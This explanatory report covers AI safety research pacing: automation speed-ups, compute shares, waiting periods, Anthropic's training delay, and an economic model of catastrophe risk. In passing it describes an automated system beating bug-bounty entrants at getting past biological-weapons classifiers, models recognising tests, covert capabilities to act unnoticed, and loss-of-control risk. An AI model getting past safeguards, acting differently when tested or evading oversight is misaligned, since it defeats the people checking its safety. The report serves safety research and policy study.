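If AI sped up the compressible work a hundredfold, the safety project would run 3.3 times faster and the capability project 9.2 times faster. The gap widens as AI improves, and further gains in the agents barely help the safety team. The safety team would gain more by shortening the steps that AI doesn't speed up, for example by agreeing on access and redactions before a model is ready.

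The share of work that AI can't speed up isn't necessarily larger in safety research than in capability research. The figures from Anthropic suggest that capability research has plenty of slow steps too. If AI made researchers 12 times faster at their own work but Anthropic's progress only doubled, Amdahl's law would put that share at about 45% for capability research. This estimate is crude because the 12 comes from an informal poll. Some safety experiments, meanwhile, are small enough to run in half an hour.

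The safety work that seems hardest to speed up is studying problems that take time to appear. Chip makers can use heat to fit nine years of wear into six weeks, but AI researchers have no similar way to speed up studies of how months of conversations with a chatbot affect people. Physical security work is also slow. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes a project to find out what it would take to do research on networks cut off from the internet. In May 2026, the company postponed the project's first deadline by four and a half months to free resources for other security work. It doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, by which time powerful AI might already exist. By October it had a working prototype, but had put less effort into the physical controls.

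### Safety's share of people and computing power

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. AI-led research and development used about 12%.

The 6% figure covers one week at one company, Anthropic, which calculated it itself. METR had planned to check how Anthropic split its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. However, Anthropic proposes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that outside evaluators stationed at the company should monitor figures like this one.

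A company can give safety research a small share of its compute without neglecting it. Reading transcripts and interviewing users take little compute, while a single trial run of a new pretraining method can take a great deal. But the share will matter more if experiments run by AI agents become the main way of doing research.

Figures for staffing are older and rougher. Stephen McAleese, in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022, and that another 500 did related work such as policy. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University counted publications and put AI safety at about 2% of AI research articles from 2017 to 2022. Neither source measures the share of staff at today's leading companies who work on safety, and work classed as safety in one article may be classed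 as ordinary engineering in another.

Agents could make the shortage of people less important. In an experiment earlier in 2026, Anthropic paid about $22 per hour of work by an automated alignment researcher, including the cost of training models. At that price, $1 million buys about 45,000 hours, or more than 20 years of full-time work by one person. There would still be a shortage of people who can decide what the agents should work on and tell whether the results are right.

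### Why better models also help safety research

More capable models are better test subjects for safety research. A model that can't carry out a multi-step plan is of little use for studying whether models deceive people over a long task. Some safety techniques, such as Constitutional AI, also only work with a fairly capable model.

More capable models are also better research assistants. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". This is quite plausible inside a company, where the safety team can use a new agent on the same day as the capability team. Researchers elsewhere usually have to wait for release, and by then the model may have been helping to build its successor for months.

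The third reason for optimism is that some measures of safety improve as models become more capable, without any extra safety work. These improvements can mislead people, as *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) showed. The paper used standard capability tests to give each of dozens of models a single capability score, then calculated how closely results on each safety benchmark correlated with that score. Many correlated closely, including results on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. Models tend to do better on it simply by knowing more.

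Such a benchmark is a poor guide to what safety research has achieved. If a company trains a larger model and the score goes up, it can present ordinary capability progress as safety progress, which Ren and colleagues called "safetywashing". Safety researchers who work on raising that score may also be spending their small budget on an improvement that would have happened anyway. Other risks got worse as models became more capable. On a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons, more capable models gave more correct answers and were therefore more dangerous.

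The study covers models from 2024 and earlier, and researchers have since built better tests. In 2025, Ren and others published MASK, which measures honesty separately from accuracy. It first establishes what a model believes, then pressures the model to say something else. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Honesty was therefore a better target for safety researchers than problems that capability growth alone would solve.

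In Apollo's tests, GPT-6 Astra misbehaved far less than GPT-5.6 Sol but mentioned being tested more often than an earlier model did. A better safety score can therefore come from better training, a better understanding of instructions or a better ability to recognise a test, and customers are safer only in the first two cases. The 2024 study did not address this complication.

### What automated safety researchers have achieved

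In Anthropic's earlier experiment, nine agents worked in parallel on a training problem in which the model being trained doesn't get the correct answers. Anthropic scored their methods by how much of the resulting loss in performance they recovered, with 1.0 meaning that a method did as well as training on the correct answers. The agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. People had set the problem and the scoring rule.

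*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) is closer to everyday safety work. Chen and colleagues gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, used it to train a model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, checked the safety scores and tried again.

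Chen and colleagues measured how much of the distance to a perfect score a method covered:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the old score and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%. The 28 human researchers were experienced and had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results.

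An agent that keeps adjusting a model until its score rises may just learn to beat the test. Chen and colleagues checked for this with a benchmark the agents had not used and with Petri, a tool that puts a model through long simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. The best methods still worked, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But a model that one chip can retrain in half an hour is very small by frontier standards, so companies would still have to test the methods on their main products.

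Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly because public benchmarks for them existed. They contrast these problems with tasks such as finding out what a model knows but doesn't reveal, and scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on work that people can't reliably judge. Automating those tasks is more dangerous because an agent can make a mistake that nobody notices.

According to the October 2026 update to Anthropic's roadmap, an automated system beat people at finding ways past the company's biological weapons classifiers in 23 of 24 comparisons and drew the other. The people were taking part in bug bounties, in which Anthropic pays outsiders to find weaknesses. Between 20 April and 11 September, they tried to get past the classifiers on eight questions. Anthropic then ran its system on the same questions against three generations of classifiers, which makes 24 combinations.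 The system took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks to months for the bounties.

This helps safety testing because a company that can search a classifier for weaknesses in two days can do so before every release and still have time to fix what it finds.

But the result covers only finding attacks on one type of safeguard. It doesn't measure whether AI can repair the weaknesses or do alignment research such as finding hidden goals. The "weeks to months" figure is how long the bounties were open, and entrants may have worked for only a small part of that time. The 24 comparisons reuse the same eight questions, so they are not 24 separate tasks. Anthropic built the system, owned the classifiers and judged the results, though it plans to publish a fuller account.

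The same progress also helps attackers. Anyone with a capable enough model could build a similar system and run it against a company's classifiers. The company can test first and at greater scale, but that is an advantage only if it fixes weaknesses faster than attackers find new ones.

All three experiments had a score that an agent could raise through repeated attempts. There is good reason to expect AI to speed up that kind of safety research at least as much as capability research. The evidence is much weaker for other kinds of safety research, and METR's experience with AI-designed evaluations suggests a smaller speed-up there.

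### Low risk because of limited capabilities

The harder parts of safety research have mattered less so far because models have not been capable enough to do the worst kinds of harm. In August 2026, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this conclusion on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

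The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the document. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on several claims, which are affected differently as models improve. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to act against people's wishes without getting caught. This claim becomes harder to defend with each new generation. Another is that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, a judgment based partly on the company's experience with earlier models and partly on its alignment tests. If the tests did miss such misalignment, Anthropic considered it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The report lists several limitations,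 including that capabilities might change suddenly with scale and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

An argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited stops holding sooner when progress is faster. Suppose, for illustration, that the argument holds until the time horizon of the best models has doubled three times. Safety researchers would have 21 months to replace it at the older doubling time of seven months, but less than 11 months at a doubling time of 3.6 months. According to Anthropic's roadmap, AI could plausibly automate all the work of large, top research teams, or otherwise speed it up dramatically, as soon as early 2027. By then, the company would need evidence about alignment and safeguards strong enough to conclude that the risk is low even for a model capable of causing a catastrophe.

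## How much would waiting periods or slower development help?

If companies can't speed up safety research enough, they can give it more time, either by slowing capability research or by waiting before they use a new model. Anthropic began doing a little of both in late 2026. Estimates of how long these measures would delay dangerous capabilities range from two days to a year, depending mostly on which work has to stop.

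### Five proposals

The first four proposals in the table come from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) offered them in August as tentative ideas for US regulation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed the fifth in November.

| Proposal | Rule | Effect on the safety lag |
|---|---|---|
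| Pause | Companies stop improving frontier models for a time | Safety researchers can catch up with models that no longer change |
| Compute shares | At least 70% of compute serves customers and 25% goes to safety research, for example | Capability research slows and safety research gets more compute |
| Older assistants | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help with AI research | AI speeds up capability research less |
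| Risk ceiling | Outside assessors check that a company's risk stays below 1% a month, for example | A company has to slow down when its safeguards fall behind |
| Fixed wait | A new model may not help improve later ones for its first 60 to 90 days | Testers get more time before one of the riskiest uses begins |

Under the example compute shares, at most 5% would remain for capability research. Auditors would find it hard to tell safety research from capability research, so Lifland and colleagues would require companies to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that hid capability research in that share would reveal it to its competitors.

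The nine-month rule is a much longer version of the fixed wait. At the recent pace, the models helping with research would have time horizons less than a fifth as long as those of the newest models. The rule would also delay when a model becomes capable enough to sabotage research or to train its successor to share its goals.

The risk ceiling rewards safety most directly, because a company with better safeguards could move faster. A risk of 1% a month adds up to about 11% over a year. But somebody has to measure the risk, and METR could offer only a best guess that the risk from Anthropic's models was low. Lifland and colleagues considered a ceiling the best system in principle, but by December the AI Futures Project thought pacing based on risk assessments was not right for now and preferred caps on research compute (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

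### Ten days after registration, later up to 90

Some dangers, such as breaches like the one at Hugging Face, begin before a model is released. Others include theft of the model and misuse by employees, according to METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). A waiting period before internal use is meant to give testers a chance to act before these dangers arise.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for a waiting period. A developer would save a checkpoint, compute its hash (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the model's weights), and file the hash with an auditor. For a set number of days, staff could use that checkpoint only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems, such as those that arise when many agents work together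 or when a model remembers earlier jobs, take longer to find in more capable models.

The developer can keep training the model during the wait. If it submits a checkpoint for testing every week, the newest one its staff can use will be between 10 and 17 days old, or between 90 and 97 days old under the longest wait. Staff always have a model to use, but it is a little behind the best one. annawang considered blocking further training too, but expected developers to respond by submitting fewer checkpoints.

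The rule applies to a family of models as soon as one checkpoint is substantially more capable than the last model that completed its wait. If each checkpoint were compared only with the one before it, a company could make ten small improvements and claim that none was big enough to count. In an emergency, the auditor could let staff use one named checkpoint early, such as a patched model that could counter a harmful one already causing damage.

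Ten calendar days is much shorter than the 20 business days in the EU's code. Even if a model fails its tests, staff can start using it on day 11 unless another rule forbids it.

An auditor's register would not be enough to enforce a waiting period, because a company could file the hash and secretly use the model on chips that nobody monitors. Lifland (2026) therefore argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that even a rule about internal use requires audited records of what a company's chips are doing. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe a record that lists the purpose, model and chip-hours of every job. They think additional checks could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat.

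### What Anthropic has tried

Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development in September and a second essay on 30 November, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation and announced steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily.

Anthropic decided to delay the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

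Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capability research. This rule is narrower than annawang's because staff may use the model for any other purpose from the first day. It does nothing to prevent theft or misuse by employees during those two weeks.

The mathematician Olle Häggström found the offer far too small. In response to Amodei's first essay, he had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50 km/h. After the second essay, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) revised the slower speed from 50 to 85 km/h.

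In August, OpenAI announced that it was using new safeguards to guide its pace of development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that its Astra model might reach the company's critical threshold for cybersecurity.

### Why a six-week delay may gain only two or three days

The AI Futures Project put Anthropic's training delay into its forecasting model. According to Lifland, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low.

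Starting one training run six weeks later delays dangerously capable AI by only 2 to 3 days, because most of Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Its staff can still test new methods, prepare better data and improve existing models with reinforcement learning, and the January run can use whatever they learn.

The company can also make up lost progress faster than it lost it, if AI keeps speeding up research. A rough formula for the final delay is

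final delay = length of the stop × share of progress that stops / later pace,

where the later pace is a multiple of today's. Suppose the postponed run accounts for a fifth of progress and research later goes three times as fast. A stop of 42 days then costs 42 × 0.2 / 3 = 2.8 days. These inputs are invented, and the AI Futures Project's model is far more detailed. But even if half of all progress stopped, the final delay would be only a week.

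Anthropic's safety staff still get the full six weeks. If they find a better way to protect the weights in December, the new model will have that protection from the first day of training. Dangerous capabilities may arrive on nearly the same date, but with better safeguards. So although the 2 to 3 days are a fair measure of how much the delay slows the frontier, they are a poor measure of how much safer it makes this model.

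### What a repeated wait would add

A wait that applies to every new AI system has a larger effect, because each system helps build the next. The AI Futures Project's model gives these estimates for measures that stay in force.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks (Lifland) |
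| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 months (Lifland) |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months (Lifland) |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days (Gould and Bostock) |

The last figure in each group comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). The total delay is shorter than the sum of the waits because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If superhuman AI is six generations of Claude away, as Häggström supposes, six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days, more than twice Gould and Bostock's estimate for waits of that length.

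All of these estimates rely on the same forecasting model, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Lifland also assumed that the 60- to 90-day rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, which he calls generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, but it would let a government agency lengthen the wait substantially.

Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposed wait would not provide that much time. A cap on research compute might come closer. In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that limiting capability research to 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) by a year. In their example of a company without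 a cap, capability research uses about two-thirds of compute. They still think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up a longer-lasting system.

elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate caps as similar to waits or slightly better, and would ideally combine them. A cap slows research at once, while a wait matters more as AI does a larger share of the work. Tadepalli's analysis of Anthropic also favours caps. If growth in research compute caused more than half of the company's recent speed-up, a rule that only restricts AI assistants would leave that part alone.

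The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is more impressive as testing time, because it is two to three times as long as the EU's code suggests for testing.

### A model of how to divide the computing power

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) studies how a company's use of compute affects the chance of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, follows one company from when AI can automate coding to when AI outperforms top human experts, which takes 18 months at full speed. The company gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers.

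Capability, written F, rises from 0 to 1 over the period at the rate

φ(F) × (xK)^ε.

Here K is the company's total compute, which doubles every six months, and x is the share that goes to capability research. The term φ(F) is the help researchers get from AI, which grows tenfold by the end. The exponent ε is one half, so halving x slows progress to about 71% of its former pace instead of 50%.

A company that halved its research share from the start would finish in month 22.1, a delay of 4.1 months. Without growth in compute, the delay would be 7.5 months. Growth shortens the delay because the slower company has more chips by the time it reaches each later stage.

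Safety knowledge, S, builds up at the monthly rate

0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(s/0.05)),

where s is the share of compute for safety research. Half of the learning at the usual 5% share needs no dedicated compute, since a company also learns from studying the models it has in use. The other half has diminishing returns. Raising the safety share from 5% to 14.8%, almost three times as much, speeds up learning by only 36%.

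The danger at any moment is

(risk from current models + risk from training stronger ones) × e^−S.

Adding about 0.69 to S takes eight months at the 5% share and halves all later danger. The cumulative hazard H is the total danger over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^−H.

### Why early safety work counts for more

Knowledge reduces danger only in the months after it is gained, so it helps most if gained in the first month and almost not at all if gained in the last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hazard would be 0.1 in the first six months, 0.3 in the next six and 1.0 in the last six, and that a safety project halves all hazard after it is finished.

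| Project finished | Cumulative hazard | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.70 | 50% |
| After 6 months | 0.75 | 53% |
| After 12 months | 0.90 | 59% |
| After 18 months | 1.40 | 75% |

Finishing six months late adds little risk at first, because early models pose little danger. The same delay between months 12 and 18 adds 16 percentage points to the risk. In Gan's scenario, three-quarters of the hazard also falls in the second half of capability development.

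Using compute for safety early also takes less away from customers, because a chip is more useful to them later, when it runs a stronger model. In Gan's baseline, the ratio of safety compute to customer compute should therefore fall by at least 10% a month while both can vary freely.

The argument for starting early would weaken if better models to study and better AI assistants made safety research much more productive. In Gan's model, raising that ratio over time makes sense only if productivity rises more than 3.16-fold over the period. The advice also assumes that learning depends on the share of compute rather than the amount. If safety researchers learned more from the same share of a larger total, part of the case for starting early would disappear.

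### From 75% to 51%, on assumed inputs

Gan then limits how much service customers may lose. They value service at the square root of the product of its quality and the compute they receive, so taking away 22% of their compute reduces that value by about 11.5%. If this loss is the limit for the whole 18 months, and more of the safety compute is used early on, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If the starting probability is 25%, it falls to 14%. In both cases the cumulative hazard falls by about half.

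The 75% figure is the AI Futures Project's judgment, and nobody has measured it. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the 75% to 40%. That choice is also a judgment. The result follows from these inputs, so it isn't evidence for them. If safety research were a tenth as productive, a year of it at the 5% share would cut later danger by about 10% instead of 64%.

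In this result, the additional safety compute comes from customers, and every capability still arrives on its original date. If the company can also cut capability research, the probability falls by less than one more percentage point for the same loss to customers.

Slowing down can still help, even within the model. Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to grow, and compute moved to safety from capability research cuts about 25% more hazard than the same amount taken from customers. The drawback is that customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will eventually free up. If customers can use all of those chips, taking safety compute from them is a smaller sacrifice in the baseline than taking it from capability research, but the reverse is true if they can't use any.

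The answer also changes for a company that spends more on research. Gan finds that capability research becomes the cheaper source once it takes about 64% of compute, even if customers could use all the compute it frees. According to Anthropic's accounts for 2026, at least 73% of its compute spending is for purposes other than serving paying customers. If most of that is capability research, slowing down is the better option for Anthropic under Gan's model.

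Any such rule is risky because we don't know how productive safety research is. Gan tested this by comparing fixed shares that a regulator chose in advance with the best fixed shares chosen in hindsight. Choosing in advance led to only slightly worse outcomes in most cases, so the uncertainty is not a strong reason to delay setting a rule. The gap was larger when safety research also advanced capabilities, because the regulator then could not tell in advance how much the rule would hurt customers.

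### Rivals may not wait

A company that slows down alone may fall behind. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down unilaterally. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a shared slowdown.

Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By that standard, a 14-day wait is manageable for Anthropic. A 60- to 90-day wait could erase most of its lead over OpenAI, so a wait that long would probably require a law that binds both companies. Lifland estimates that such a law would cause a delay of 2 to 5 months, which would use up between a sixth and five-sixths of the US lead over China if Chinese companies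 kept their pace.

Slowing AI development in the US might also slow it in China. Lifland and colleagues point out that Chinese companies train on the outputs of US models and could steal US methods, so they would have less to copy if US companies advanced more slowly. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the more important American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China. As AI takes over more research, that compute can increasingly substitute for researchers.

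Parrack also considers what happens if China pools its compute and the United States can't. If five US companies split the American total equally, each would have less than twice the compute of a single Chinese project. The advantage would shrink further if export controls on chips failed.

Gan's main model treats the rival only as a deadline: the company can't delay any capability by more than 12 months. The rival doesn't respond to what the company does. Gan covers competing labs and agreements between countries in two companion papers.

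An older scheme, *Coordinated Pausing*, would reduce the disadvantage of stopping first. When one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer pauses, and the others are told and pause related work too. They resume only after adequate precautions are in place. The scheme depends on every developer admitting when its model fails a test, even though doing so will hold up the whole industry.

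The disagreement over a full pause is mainly about how long safety research needs. Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, and that companies can make the risks very small with the right choices. Lifland thinks making the risks that small will take many years, far longer than the US lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an agreement with China. If the talks failed, he would resume as slowly as the competition allowed. If Lifland is right that safety research needs many years, a 90-day wait is far too short, whatever rivals do.

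### Unused improvements can pile up

Stopping one part of AI development while the rest continues creates what researchers call an overhang. Suppose a company starts no large training runs for six months but keeps improving its methods. Researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind estimated that efficiency grows sixfold a year. At that rate, the same chips would do about 2.4 times as much by the end of the six months. If the company also doubled its compute, its next run could be effectively almost five times as large. Testers would then face one large jump instead of several smaller ones, with no intermediate models to learn from.

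In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) raises a related worry that AI development might resume in a worse position after a pause. Leicht sees more promise in adjusting the speed of development to what security and institutions can handle.

The objection is weaker against Anthropic's delay, since six weeks of improvement in methods would make the run only about 1.2 times as efficient. It also matters less for annawang's rule, which lets training continue to avoid this problem. A compute cap slows the research that produces new methods, so fewer accumulate. But lifting a cap suddenly would also cause a jump in progress, because raising capability research from 15% to 66% of compute in one day would roughly double its pace under Gan's formula. A regulator would do better to lift the cap in steps.

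*Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying a model's public release unless companies also delay development and internal use. Otherwise, a company keeps building on a model the public has never used, and outsiders can't see the growing gap between its internal and public models.

### Safety researchers need the new models too

A pause would leave safety researchers with the models they already have. They could learn a great deal more about those models, but could not study problems that appear only in stronger ones. The waiting periods would restrict safety research less. annawang allows safety testing from the first day, and Anthropic's 14-day rule allows any kind of safety research, including work that uses the new model as an assistant.

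However, safety research overlaps with capabilities research. A company that may use its newest model only for safety research would have to decide which projects qualify, and it has a reason to include borderline ones. The AI Futures Project's requirement to publish the results would discourage this, but it would also share any capability gains with foreign rivals.

A wait before internal use helps researchers outside the companies only if the company gives them access to the model. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) proposes making a model available to the public for at least 90 days before it may help build its successor. Outside researchers could use that time to study the model, and ordinary users would come across problems that testers had missed. The drawback is that early public release also creates opportunities for misuse, so safeguards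 would have to be ready first.

### What companies do with the time

Waiting can increase risk if researchers learn too little in the extra time. In Gan's model, slower development means spending more months with each generation of models, and every month brings another chance of misuse or loss of control. At the assumed productivity of safety research, the extra time for learning reduces risk by more than five times as much as the longer exposure increases it. But if safety research were less than about 16% as productive as assumed, slowing capability research on its own would raise the probability of catastrophe.

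Anthropic's 14-day rule forbids one use of a new model but doesn't require anyone to test it in the meantime, whereas annawang's version requires testing. Testers would get more done under either rule if they had their software and access ready beforehand, since setup can otherwise take up most of a two-week wait.

The six-week delay has a more definite purpose. Six weeks may be enough to repair known weaknesses in a security system or to run existing alignment tests properly, but it is far too short for the step-by-step theoretical work that Soares described. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, notes that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to alignment and safety, which could matter for longer than the delay.
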